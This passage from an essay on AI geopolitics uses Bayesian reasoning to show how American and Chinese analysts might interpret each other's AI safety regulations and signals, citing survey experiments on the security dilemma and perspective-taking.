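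Differences over the ratio last much longer than differences in starting points, which fade as evidence accumulates. After five independent measures with a ratio of 4, the optimist and the pessimist would both be above 0.99. If the pessimist instead used a ratio of 1.25, the same five measures would bring him only to 0.43.

Much of the Western argument about China seems to be of the kind that is harder to resolve. Both sides have read the AI Safety Governance Framework, so more translations of it won't settle the disagreement. They disagree about what an unconcerned Chinese government would have published, which depends on Chinese politics: how much freedom regulators have, what they gain from new rules, and whether anyone in the leadership reads their drafts.

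A low ratio isn't necessarily a sign of motivated reading, since the pessimist may be right about the security services. But his own figures commit him to lowering his estimate from 0.20 to 0.12 if China fails to pass the law, so he can't consistently lower it if the law passes too. Someone who would call the law a cover for censorship, and its absence proof of indifference, is making that mistake, which is a way to detect motivated reading. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they take new rules as a sign of concern and missing rules as a sign of careful preparation.

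Observers can also ask whether they would judge the same act differently if another country had done it. An American who dismisses China's framework because it is voluntary should dismiss American testing that depends on companies' goodwill too, unless he can explain how the two cases differ. It would also help to write down the two percentages before a government acts, because they are harder to adjust afterwards without noticing.

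### How Beijing may read Washington

Chinese officials face the same problem when they read American signals, and they have less reason to give those signals the benefit of the doubt. In a survey experiment in the United States and China, published in 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. The respondents were ordinary citizens, so this is only indirect evidence about China's leaders.

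Imagining the other side's point of view, which is the usual advice, changed which policies people preferred in the same experiment, but often towards escalation. Perhaps someone who pictures a frightened rival also pictures what that rival might do next. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also treats perspective-taking as a remedy with risks. It can also turn into mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as we do. An American who knows that Congress, the White House and California disagree about AI may expect Beijing to see three separate actors, but Chinese analysts may see one government sending a confusing message.

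If Chinese committees resemble the groups in the 2025 experiment, an unfavourable opinion they formed of the United States when it restricted chip exports in 2022 could outlast several later gestures. Washington also can't assume that being a democracy will make it more credible. Fearon expected democracies to signal more credibly, but Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that even Americans saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers.

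An American government that wants Beijing to believe it is worried about AI has to choose signals that Chinese analysts think a worried government would be more likely to send than an unworried one. Joint testing of models may look generous to American officials, but it will not sway a Chinese analyst who suspects it is meant to gather intelligence.

If the United States imposed a binding limit on its own developers without demanding anything of China, the move would be harder to explain as a trap. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% probability that the United States is concerned, and thinks a concerned government would impose such a limit 40% of the time and an unconcerned one 10% of the time. Seeing the limit would raise the analyst's probability to 50%.
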